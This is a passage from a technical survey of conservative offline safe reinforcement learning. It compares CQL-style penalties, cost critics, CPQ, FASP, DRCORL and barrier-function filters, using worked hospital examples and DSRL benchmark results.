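When $\lambda$ is above 1, the penalty therefore makes the unseen action look better.

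Suppose the hospital records side effects in units ten times as large, so A costs 0.8, B costs 0.1 and the limit is 0.2. The best permitted policy mixes A and B, so their scores must be equal, which happens at $\lambda=40/7$, or about 5.71. Treatment C does not appear in the records. Both critics happen to estimate it correctly at first, and then the penalty lowers both estimates by 0.8. For simplicity, the estimates for A and B stay the same.

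| Treatment | Estimated reward | Estimated cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.8 | 5.43 |
| B | 6 | 0.1 | 5.43 |
| C, before the penalty | 8 | 0.9 | 2.86 |
| C, after the penalty | 7.2 | 0.1 | 6.63 |

C now has the highest score. Its estimated cost is also below the limit $\kappa$, so a policy that gives C to everyone would pass a check based on that estimate. The policy's real cost is 0.9, which is 4.5 times the limit.

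In the original units, A and B have equal scores at $\lambda=4/7$, and lowering both of C's estimates by the same amount makes C less attractive. The same penalty can therefore discourage unseen actions or fail to, depending on the units the hospital uses to count side effects, so it is a poor safeguard.

#### Reversing the penalty

The survey by Bloor and colleagues describes the reversed version, in which CQL minimises a cost instead of maximising a reward. The penalty should raise the estimates of unseen actions and lower those of recorded ones:

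$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\left[\log\sum_a\exp\left(-Q_c(s,a)\right)+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta}\left[Q_c(s,a)\right]\right].$$

The survey's formula subtracts the log-sum-exp instead of adding it. As printed, the penalty would lower the estimates of all actions, which contradicts the explanation beside it.

In that survey, cost is the only objective, so the reversed formula is ordinary CQL with the reward set to $-c$. It works less well for enforcing a separate cost limit. Xu and colleagues argue against just reversing CQL's two terms, because raising the estimated cost of everything the policy does hurts performance when its actions are already in the data. For the permitted policy in the two-treatment example, with $\mu$ equal to the policy and $\alpha=1$, the reversed version of Equation 2 gives an average cost of 2.51 instead of the true 2, so the program would reject the best permitted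 policy. The average errs on the side of caution, but the estimates for individual treatments may not. The reversed penalty lowers A's estimated cost from 8 to 7.29, because the policy gives A less often than the doctors did.

Other standard techniques also need care when applied to cost. Xu and colleagues use the lower of two critics' estimates for reward but not for cost, because it would underestimate cost. *LexiSafe* (2026) trains its cost values with an asymmetric loss, also to avoid underestimates.

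The original sign of CQL's penalty is correct if a higher number means more safety. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, train a function that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. A filter uses this function to correct a controller's unsafe commands. They add a CQL-style penalty that lowers the function's values for states reached by randomly sampled actions, so unfamiliar states look less safe. They leave out the part of CQL's penalty that would raise the values of recorded states, because they want those values to depend mainly on the rest of the loss, which enforces the conditions for a valid filter. In their tests, the function generally did worse with that part included.

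### Subtracting cost from reward

The strongest objection to this argument is that CQL does not need a cost critic, because one could replace the reward with $r-\lambda c$ and run the algorithm unchanged. The costs then enter the targets, so the two hospitals' datasets are no longer identical, and CQL lowers its estimates of the combined quantity for unseen actions, which is the correct direction.

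Subtracting cost from the reward works if the trade-off between them is known and fixed. In the prior-authorization task, the reward fell by 0.1 for each passage read. If that is the true cost of reading a passage, maximising the combined reward is the right aim, and there is no separate limit to respect.

A limit is different because it applies however high the reward is. In the two-treatment example with $\lambda=1$ and $\alpha=1$, CQL gives A to 12.5% of patients, for an expected cost of 1.88, which is within the limit. If A's reward then rises from 10 to 20, CQL gives A to everyone at the same $\lambda$, and the cost rises to 8. Enforcing the same limit now requires a different $\lambda$.

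The right $\lambda$ also depends on the strength of CQL's penalty.

| $\lambda$ | Expected cost at $\alpha=1$ | Expected cost at $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 6.25 |
| 0.5 | 4.94 | 4.72 |
| 1 | 1.88 | 3.19 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.66 |

More pessimism about the combined reward can produce a more dangerous policy. At $\lambda=1$, raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 takes the policy from inside the limit to well outside it. Subtracting cost from the reward pushes the policy away from A, but the conservative penalty pulls it back towards the doctors' choices, and they gave A half the time. To reach a cost of exactly 2, $\lambda$ has to be 0.98 at $\alpha=1$ and 1.39 at $\alpha=2$.

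#### Finding λ from records alone

The table was easy to compute because the example gives the true costs. In practice, someone has to try a value of $\lambda$, train a policy, estimate its cost and adjust $\lambda$. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) automates a loop of this kind. An offline algorithm learns from the combined reward, and a second algorithm updates $\lambda$. According to the paper, meeting a limit typically requires estimating a new policy's cost from old records, which is highly unstable and prone to error.

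The basic estimation method, importance sampling, weights each recorded episode by how much more likely it is under the new policy than under the old one. In the example, the permitted policy gives B with probability 6/7 and the doctors gave it with probability 1/2, so each decision to give B has a weight of 12/7. An episode's weight is the product of its decisions' weights. After 20 decisions, an episode with B every time would have a weight of about 48,000, but only about one recorded episode in a million would look like that, so a few episodes could determine the whole estimate.

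Bloor and colleagues describe a worse case, common in industry, in which the old controller always chooses the same action in a given state and the new policy chooses another. The weight is then zero, and the records contain no information about the new policy's cost. The estimates also assume that the system has not changed since the data were collected, which may be false for ageing equipment. Using the critic instead of importance sampling avoids the extreme weights but again requires estimates for actions missing from the data. A critic for $r-\lambda c$ does not help either, because it does not separate a low cost from a high reward.

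### A budget built into the reward

Sometimes exceeding the cost limit already affects the reward. *SeqRoute* (Xu, Zheng and Wang, 2026) used CQL to choose between two language models for each message in a conversation. The small model has 8 billion parameters, and the large one has 70 billion and costs ten times as much per token. Each conversation lasts up to four turns and has a token budget, so the program has to save the large model for the messages that most need it.

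SeqRoute includes the remaining budget in the state. The reward for each turn is a quality score between 0 and 1, and running out of budget ends the conversation with a penalty of 5. The original conversations had no budgets, so the researchers replayed each one under five different budgets and worked out when each budget would have run out. The replays are valid because the budget does not affect what the models write or what the user asks next. Replaying turned 10,000 starting questions, with both models' answers at every turn, into 2.38 million transitions.

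Cost now appears in both the states and the rewards, so CQL can learn to save. After training, the program also subtracts $\lambda$ times each model's typical token cost from its Q-value, which makes it possible to adjust spending without retraining. In 10,000 test conversations with a budget of 5,000 tokens, the results were:

| Method | Ran out of budget | Share of turns with the large model |
|---|---|---|
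| Imitation | 31.8% | 47.6% |
| CQL, $\lambda=0$ | 24.3% | 39.3% |
| CQL, $\lambda=0.0001$ | 7.2% | 5.6% |
| CQL, $\lambda=0.0005$ | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Large model only if the budget per remaining turn covers it | 0.1% | 57.4% |

CQL did better than imitation, but without the extra subtraction, almost a quarter of conversations still ran out of tokens. With a budget of 1,500 tokens, 79.4% ran out. A penalty of 5 discourages running out but does not forbid it, because a gain of 0.1 in quality offsets a 2% risk of losing 5.

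Getting the rate down to 5% required $\lambda=0.00015$, which the researchers found by testing many settings. They could do this because they knew the token costs and could simulate the budget exactly. A hospital can't tune $\lambda$ this way because it can't look up the side effects of a new treatment plan.

The simple rule in the last row almost never ran out of tokens and used the large model in more than half the turns. It used 3,837 tokens per conversation, versus 921 for CQL at $\lambda=0.0005$, but unused tokens have no value if the only requirement is to stay within the budget. The paper reports an average return of −2.94 for the rule and −2.95 for CQL's best setting, but these returns are hard to interpret because they are negative even for methods that almost never run out.

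The paper attributes the restraint in using the large model to CQL's penalty, arguing that the data rarely contain that model when the budget is low, so CQL lowers its value there. But according to the appendix, each model accounts for exactly half the recorded actions, because the researchers recorded both models' answers at every turn. If the split is also even when the budget is low, neither action is rare, and the penalty pulls their values together. With the paper's $\alpha$ of 5, a true difference of 5.5 in favour of the small model would shrink to about 1 if the values were stored in a table. The restraint then probably comes from including the budget in the state and from the penalty for running out of budget, while CQL's pessimism weakens it.

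## Methods that add a cost limit to conservative learning

To enforce a cost limit, a program needs a separate cost critic that tends to overestimate the cost of unfamiliar actions. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues trained such a critic by reversing the sign of CQL's penalty in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), published the same year as CQL. They used it for online learning, where a simulated robot has to try new actions without failing too often. Offline methods soon followed, but they required other changes besides reversing the sign.

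### The reversed penalty in online learning

In this online setting, the cost is 1 if the robot fails catastrophically and 0 otherwise, and a failure ends the episode. The cost critic $Q_c(s,a)$ therefore estimates the probability of failure. It minimises

$$-\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q_c(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q_c(s,a)]\right)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_D\left[(Q_c(s,a)-y_c)^2\right],$$

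where $y_c$ is the recorded cost plus the discounted cost estimate for the next state. In a table, the same algebra as for CQL gives $Q_c=y_c+\alpha(\pi/\beta-1)$. The average over the policy's actions rises by $\alpha$ times the chi-squared divergence, and CQL lowers its average by the same amount.

Before each step, the program draws an action from the policy and rejects it if its estimated risk is above a threshold. After 100 rejections, it takes the drawn action with the lowest estimated risk. The threshold is $1-\gamma$ times the difference between the permitted failure rate and the robot's failure rate in the previous round. With $\gamma=0.99$, a permitted rate of 10% and no failures in the previous round, the threshold is 0.1%.

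Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove a bound on the probability of failure after each policy update. One term of the bound is $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\delta$ limits the size of an update and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average change in risk that the update causes in any state. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, this term is $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$. Because a bound on a probability is useful only below 1, $\epsilon_C$ would have to be under about 0.0007.

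In simulation, the method cut the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) later tested the same kind of critic on a simple system with a known exact answer and found that it overestimated cost as intended.

### CPQ: raising the cost of unfamiliar actions only

Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), from Xu and colleagues, works offline. It first checks which of the policy's actions are missing from the data, so that it does not raise the estimated cost of actions the data covers well.

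The check uses a conditional variational autoencoder. Its encoder maps a state and action to a bell curve over a hidden code, and training pulls the curves for recorded actions towards a standard bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. CPQ flags an action if the KL divergence between its curve and the standard one is at least $d$. For example, if the code is a single number, a curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.9 has a divergence of 0.14, and a curve with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5 has a divergence of 4.8, so a threshold of $d = 1$ would flag only the second.

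The encoder is also a network trained only on recorded actions, so it may give an unfamiliar action a code similar to theirs. CPQ would then fail to detect that the action is missing from the data.

Let $\nu$ be the distribution of flagged actions. CPQ's cost critic minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_D\left[(Q_c(s,a)-y_c)^2\right]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\nu}\left[Q_c(s,a)\right].$$

| Method | The critic estimates | Term added to the Bellman error |
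|---|---|---|
| CQL | Reward | $+\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_\mu[Q]-\mathbb{E}_\beta[Q]\right)$ |
| Conservative safety critics | Cost | $-\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[Q_c]-\mathbb{E}_\beta[Q_c]\right)$ |
| CPQ | Cost | $-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\nu[Q_c]$ |

The minus sign is the reversal. CPQ has no separate term for recorded actions, because the Bellman error keeps their estimates in place.

At each state, the program draws several actions from the policy and averages the estimated costs of the flagged ones. If it flags none, the loss contains only the Bellman error. The weight $\alpha$ grows until the average cost of flagged actions reaches 1.5 times the limit, but a flagged action can still have an estimate below the limit. For example, if the limit $\kappa$ is 2 and two flagged actions have estimates of 1 and 5, their average is 3, so $\alpha$ stops growing while the first action still appears to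 be within the limit.

### Excluding costly actions from the reward backup

CPQ then uses the cost critic to decide which actions may contribute to the reward targets:

$$y_r=r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,m(s',a')\,Q_r(s',a').$$

The indicator $m(s',a')$ is 1 if the action's estimated cost is at most $\kappa$ and 0 otherwise, so an action whose estimated cost exceeds $\kappa$ contributes nothing. The policy maximises the same product of indicator and reward estimate.

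Zero is a pessimistic value only if rewards are never negative, which CPQ assumes. In the prior-authorization task, reading each passage had a reward of −0.1, so an excluded action valued at 0 could rank above a permitted action with a negative value.

In the two-day hospital example, every patient got treatment A on one day and B on the other. The cost limit was 10, and CQL chose A on both days, for a cost of 16. CPQ finds that A costs 8 on day two, which is within the limit, so it keeps A. On day one, A would bring the total cost to 16, so CPQ excludes it and chooses B. It therefore gives B and then A, for a total reward of 16 and a total cost of 9.

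However, CPQ is stricter than the limit on average cost requires. In the one-day example with a limit of 2, it excludes A because A's own cost is 8. Every patient gets B, although the average cost would stay within the limit if one in seven got A.

### What CPQ's theorems assume

Under Theorem 1, a large enough $\alpha$ pushes the estimated cost of a flagged action to the limit or above if the action is at most $\epsilon$ times as likely in the data as under $\nu$. The theorem requires every flagged action to have some records. Like CQL's theorems, it therefore does not cover actions with no records, such as the dose of four units that no doctor ever gave.

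The published threshold for $\alpha$ assumes that the matrix $I-\gamma P^\pi$ has no negative entries, which is not true in general. A simple alternative threshold avoids this assumption. In the tabular case, one round of training adds $\frac{\alpha}{2}\cdot\frac{\nu}{\beta}$ to an action's estimated cost. This is at least $\alpha/(2\epsilon)$ for the actions in the theorem, and later rounds can only add more. So $\alpha\ge2\epsilon(\kappa-Q_c)$, where $Q_c$ is the true cost, is enough to raise the estimate to at least $\kappa$. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\kappa=2$, an $\alpha$ of 0.4 is enough even for an action whose true cost is zero.

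According to Theorem 2, the final policy satisfies the limit in every recorded state. The proof relies on the policy's objective, which contains only estimated costs, so the policy could still violate the limit if the recorded costs happened to be low by chance. The proof also requires at least one permitted action in each state. If the critic estimates that every action is over the limit, the objective is zero whatever the policy does, so it does not steer the policy towards the least harmful action.

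### Experiments against Lagrange multipliers

The usual alternative to CPQ's indicator is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight $\lambda$ that the program adjusts while solving

$$\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\mathbb{E}[Q_r]-\lambda\left(\mathbb{E}[Q_c]-\kappa\right).$$

The weight rises while the estimated cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Xu and colleagues combined this with BCQ and BEAR, two policy-restricting methods that preceded CQL.

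They tested the methods on three simulated walking and running robots, with joint torque as the cost. Each dataset contained two million transitions from the mixture of safe and unsafe behaviour described earlier. CPQ earned more reward than both combinations and stayed within the limit. BEAR needed one multiplier for cost and another for closeness to the data, and the two grew alternately until the reward had little influence. BCQ's learning curves zigzagged for a similar reason.

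CPQ's cost was sometimes well below the limit, and Xu and colleagues attribute this to the detector mistakenly flagging recorded actions. They did not test CQL with a multiplier, so their comparison does not show how well that more direct combination would perform.

In the CPQ paper's preliminary tests, a multiplier did not work well with CPQ's own cost critic. The network carries the raised costs over to similar recorded actions, and the backups pass these errors to earlier states. A multiplier responds to the size of the errors. An indicator depends only on whether the estimate is over the limit, so it treats flagged actions with estimated costs of 3 and 300 the same.

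### Pessimism about both quantities

Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, keep the multiplier but change both critics. Their method, FASP, raises the cost estimates of unsafe and unfamiliar actions and also lowers their reward estimates. If both change by $x$, the combined score becomes

$$(Q_r-x)-\lambda(Q_c+x)=Q_r-\lambda Q_c-(1+\lambda)x.$$

The score therefore always falls, whatever units the cost uses. In the earlier example with $\lambda=5.71$, applying CQL's penalty to both critics raised the score of the unrecorded treatment C from 2.86 to 6.63 and made it the best choice. If each critic's value instead changes by the same 0.8 in the direction FASP uses, the score falls to −2.51.

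FASP identifies unsafe actions from the costs that follow them in the records. Its feasibility score is the largest discounted cost within the next $H$ steps, with a discount factor of 0.95. A cost of 1 that occurs 13 steps later gives a score of 0.51, just over the usual threshold of 0.5, so the action counts as unsafe. An autoencoder then generates further examples, and a classifier picks out the unsafe ones. To get unfamiliar examples, FASP gives the autoencoder cost budgets and feasibility scores outside the recorded range and keeps the outputs that the autoencoder reconstructs badly.

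The formula for the reward critic has a sign error. As printed, it would raise the reward estimates of unsafe actions, contrary to the constraint it should enforce. The paper also derives a cap on these estimates that should rank every unsafe action below every safe one. The derivation treats the cap as a reward per step, but the loss applies it to a discounted sum of rewards. If rewards are negative, a safe action's value can be far below the cap, so the ranking can fail.

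### An upper bound from several cost critics

DRCORL, a diffusion-regularised method from Guo and colleagues, combines a cost critic with direct imitation. It first trains a diffusion model, which generates samples by gradually removing noise, to copy the recorded behaviour. It then trains a simpler, faster policy and penalises it for moving away from that model.

DRCORL raises the estimated cost of everything the policy does, without checking whether the data contain it. (The printed loss has the reward where the cost should be, which appears to be a misprint.) It also trains several cost critics and compares an upper confidence bound with the limit:

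$$Q_c^{\text{UCB}}=\text{mean of the estimates}+k\times\text{their standard deviation}.$$

Suppose three critics estimate a cost of 1.4, 1.7 and 2.0. The mean is 1.7, which is within a limit of 2. With $k=2$ the bound is 2.19, so DRCORL treats the policy as too costly. As with the uncertainty penalties for reward, the method fails if all the critics make the same mistake.

DRCORL improves only reward when the bound is clearly below the limit, and reduces only cost when the bound is clearly above it. In between, it removes from each update any part that works against the other, then averages the two. For example, if the reward update is $(1,0)$ and the cost update is $(-1,1)$, the corrected updates are $(0.5,0.5)$ and $(0,1)$. Their average, $(0.25,0.75)$, makes some progress on both reward and cost.

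Li, Kooij and Spaan use a different, online method to guard against underestimating cost. Their critics predict many quantiles of the future cost, and the method pools these quantiles and discards the lowest.

### Scores on a shared benchmark

Most of these comparisons use DSRL. Liu, Guo and colleagues built it because D4RL records no costs, and described it in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). DSRL has 38 simulated tasks, from robot control to driving, with more than 75,000 recorded episodes. They collected the data from controllers trained under different cost limits, then thinned out groups of similar episodes so that the rest cover a wide range of rewards and costs.

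The normalised reward is 0 for the lowest episode return observed on the task and 1 for the highest. The normalised cost is the policy's average cost per episode divided by the limit, so a policy meets the limit when this value is 1 or below. Liu and colleagues rank safety above reward, so a high reward does not make up for a normalised cost of 1.5.

The table shows how many tasks each method passed. The averages come from the nine tasks that Tao and colleagues tested. DRCORL's result comes from four velocity tasks, where robots should run fast without exceeding a speed limit.

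| Method | Passed, nine tasks | Average reward | Average cost | Passed, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all data | 0 | 0.57 | 4.11 | 0 |
| Imitation of safe episodes | 7 | 0.56 | 0.81 | – |
| BCQ with a multiplier | 0 | 0.77 | 8.35 | 1 |
| BEAR with a multiplier | 2 | 0.47 | 5.69 | 2 |
| CPQ | 5 | 0.16 | 2.70 | 3 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 5 | 0.75 | 1.11 | 0 |
| FISOR | 8 | 0.48 | 0.26 | – |
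| FASP | 9 | 0.72 | 0.09 | – |
| DRCORL | – | – | – | 4 |

The Constrained Decision Transformer predicts actions from past steps and from target totals for reward and cost. FISOR is designed to prevent all violations and optimizes for reward only in states from which it predicts they can be avoided.

The methods that only add a multiplier did badly. BCQ had the highest average reward, but its average cost was more than eight times the limit. Imitating only the safe episodes passed on more tasks than CPQ and earned much more reward, so a new method should beat this simple baseline on this benchmark. FASP clearly does. But the developers of FASP and DRCORL reported their own results, and FASP's are based on three training runs with 20 test episodes each.

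The two papers' results also differ for the older methods. On the hopper's velocity task, CPQ has a normalised cost of 15.31 in Tao and colleagues' results and 0.00 in Guo and colleagues' results. For the running robot, its cost is 0.71 in Tao and colleagues' results and 14.7 in Guo and colleagues' results. These differences are large enough to change the ranking, so the counts are only a rough guide.

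#### Why the costs are hard to compare

Papers set different cost limits. According to *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the standard DSRL evaluation tests each method at three limits, which are 10, 20 and 40 for some groups of tasks and 20, 40 and 80 for another. Guo and colleagues use a limit of 10 for their main results, and *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a strict limit of 5. A policy with a cost of 15 would therefore meet a limit of 20 but exceed a limit of 10 or 5.

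The formulas also differ. DSRL divides the policy's cost by the limit, while Guo and colleagues subtract the lowest recorded cost before dividing. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) also subtracts it, but divides by the range of recorded costs instead of the limit. Suppose the limit is 20, recorded episode costs range from 12 to 100, and the policy's cost is 30, which is 50% over the limit. DSRL's formula gives 1.5, Guo and colleagues' gives 0.90, and the one in *Beyond Hard Constraints* gives 0.20. The first two formulas give the same result if the lowest recorded cost is zero.

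Discounting can cause a similar mistake inside a method. A cost of 0.02 at each of 1,000 steps adds up to 20, but with $\gamma=0.99$ the discounted sum is only about 2. A program that compares a discounted estimate with an undiscounted limit of 20 would therefore allow roughly ten times the intended cost. *Beyond Hard Constraints* adjusts its budget to the length of the task.

Passing a test in a simulator is also weaker than a guarantee from the data. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) presents a procedure meant to provide a statistical guarantee, with cost limits of 20 and 25. The procedure certified four of 15 DSRL tasks. On the other 11, it returned a cautious choice and marked it as uncertified.

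### Too much caution and too few safe records

Excessive caution can reduce reward, as CPQ's low average shows. On the ant-like robot's velocity task, CPQ stayed within the cost limit but scored −1.02 for reward, far below the worst return on DSRL's scale. Imitation of safe episodes scored 0.98 on the same task and also stayed within the limit.

Tao and colleagues measured caution more directly by varying how far ahead FASP looks for danger. Each cell gives the reward, then the cost.

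| Steps ahead | Car on a circle | Point robot reaching goals | Ant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 / 2.40 | 0.97 / 4.50 | 1.21 / 2.66 |
| 6 | 1.00 / 0.89 | 0.83 / 1.13 | 0.89 / 1.22 |
| 14 | 0.67 / 0.02 | 0.86 / 0.46 | 0.83 / 0.07 |
| 24 | 0.62 / 0.00 | 0.31 / 0.13 | 0.41 / 0.00 |
| 32 | 0.53 / 0.00 | 0.29 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

With a one-step lookahead, FASP exceeds the cost limit on every task, and with 32 steps the ant earns no reward. Six steps work best for the car and 14 for the other two. FASP uses 14 by default, which reduces the car's reward by a third.

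Caution about unfamiliar actions can be dangerous when the data contain few safe episodes. Suppose the doctors gave the harmful treatment A to 95% of patients and the safer treatment B to 5%, and the policy now always gives B. With $\alpha=1$, the reversed penalty of Bharadhwaj and colleagues raises B's estimated cost from 1 to 20 and lowers A's from 8 to 7, so the safer treatment appears more dangerous because it is rare in the data.

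CPQ avoids this if its detector classifies B as part of the data. If the detector flags B as outside the data, B's estimated cost may rise above the limit of 2. A's cost is already above the limit, so CPQ would then exclude both treatments and give the policy no basis for choosing between them. DRCORL's imitation penalty pulls the policy towards A. Guo and colleagues list robustness to data quality as an open problem.

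Generated examples may help when data are merely scarce. Tao and colleagues trained policies for three driving tasks on as little as a quarter of the records. FASP stayed within the cost limit, while policies trained to imitate safe episodes exceeded it. The test reduced the total amount of data but did not specifically remove safe episodes.

### Limits on every state

A method can meet a limit on average cost and still commit individual violations. On the velocity tasks, each step over the speed limit adds 1 to the cost. With a cost limit of 20, a normalised cost of 0.94 means about 19 such steps per episode, and the policy still passes. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* therefore describes its DSRL results as empirical safety under this test, not as safety in every state.

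The barrier functions of Tabbara and Sibai address each state separately. The function $B(x)$ is positive in safe states, and a command $u$ is acceptable if

$$\dot B(x,u)+\eta B(x)\ge0,$$

where $\dot B$ is the rate at which $B$ changes under the command and $\eta$ is a positive number. With $\eta=1$ and $B=0.5$, the value may fall by at most 0.5 per second. At $B=0$ it may not fall at all, so a system that starts in the safe region cannot leave it. The filter replaces an unacceptable command with the nearest acceptable one. To predict $\dot B$, it needs a model of how the system responds to commands, which the program also learns from the records.

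This argument is valid only if the learned function and model are accurate. The CQL-style penalty helps because it steers the filter away from unfamiliar states, where it is likely to be wrong. Tabbara and Sibai tested the filter with five controllers on each of two velocity tasks:

| | No filter | Filter without the penalty | Filter with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers within the average limit | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
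| Average cost, swimmer | 1.49 | 2.34 | 0.59 |
| Average reward, swimmer | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Average cost, hopper | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Average reward, hopper | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Without the penalty, the filter made the swimmer less safe. In a navigation task with camera images, an imitation controller collided in 36% of runs. Adding the filter without the penalty reduced this to 6%, and adding the filter with the penalty reduced it to zero. In a simpler version without images, both filters prevented all collisions.

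The filter does not keep every state safe, since a perfect filter would bring the remaining costs on these tasks to zero. With BCQ and a multiplier as the controller, the cost stayed above even the limit on average cost, at 1.40 for the swimmer and 1.16 for the hopper. Tabbara and Sibai offer no formal guarantee. In their tests, FISOR, which also aims for safety in every state, had costs close to zero (0.01 and 0.03), but its rewards were only −0.08 and 0.08. Imitation of safe episodes with the conservative filter had costs of 0.03 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.45 and 0.56.
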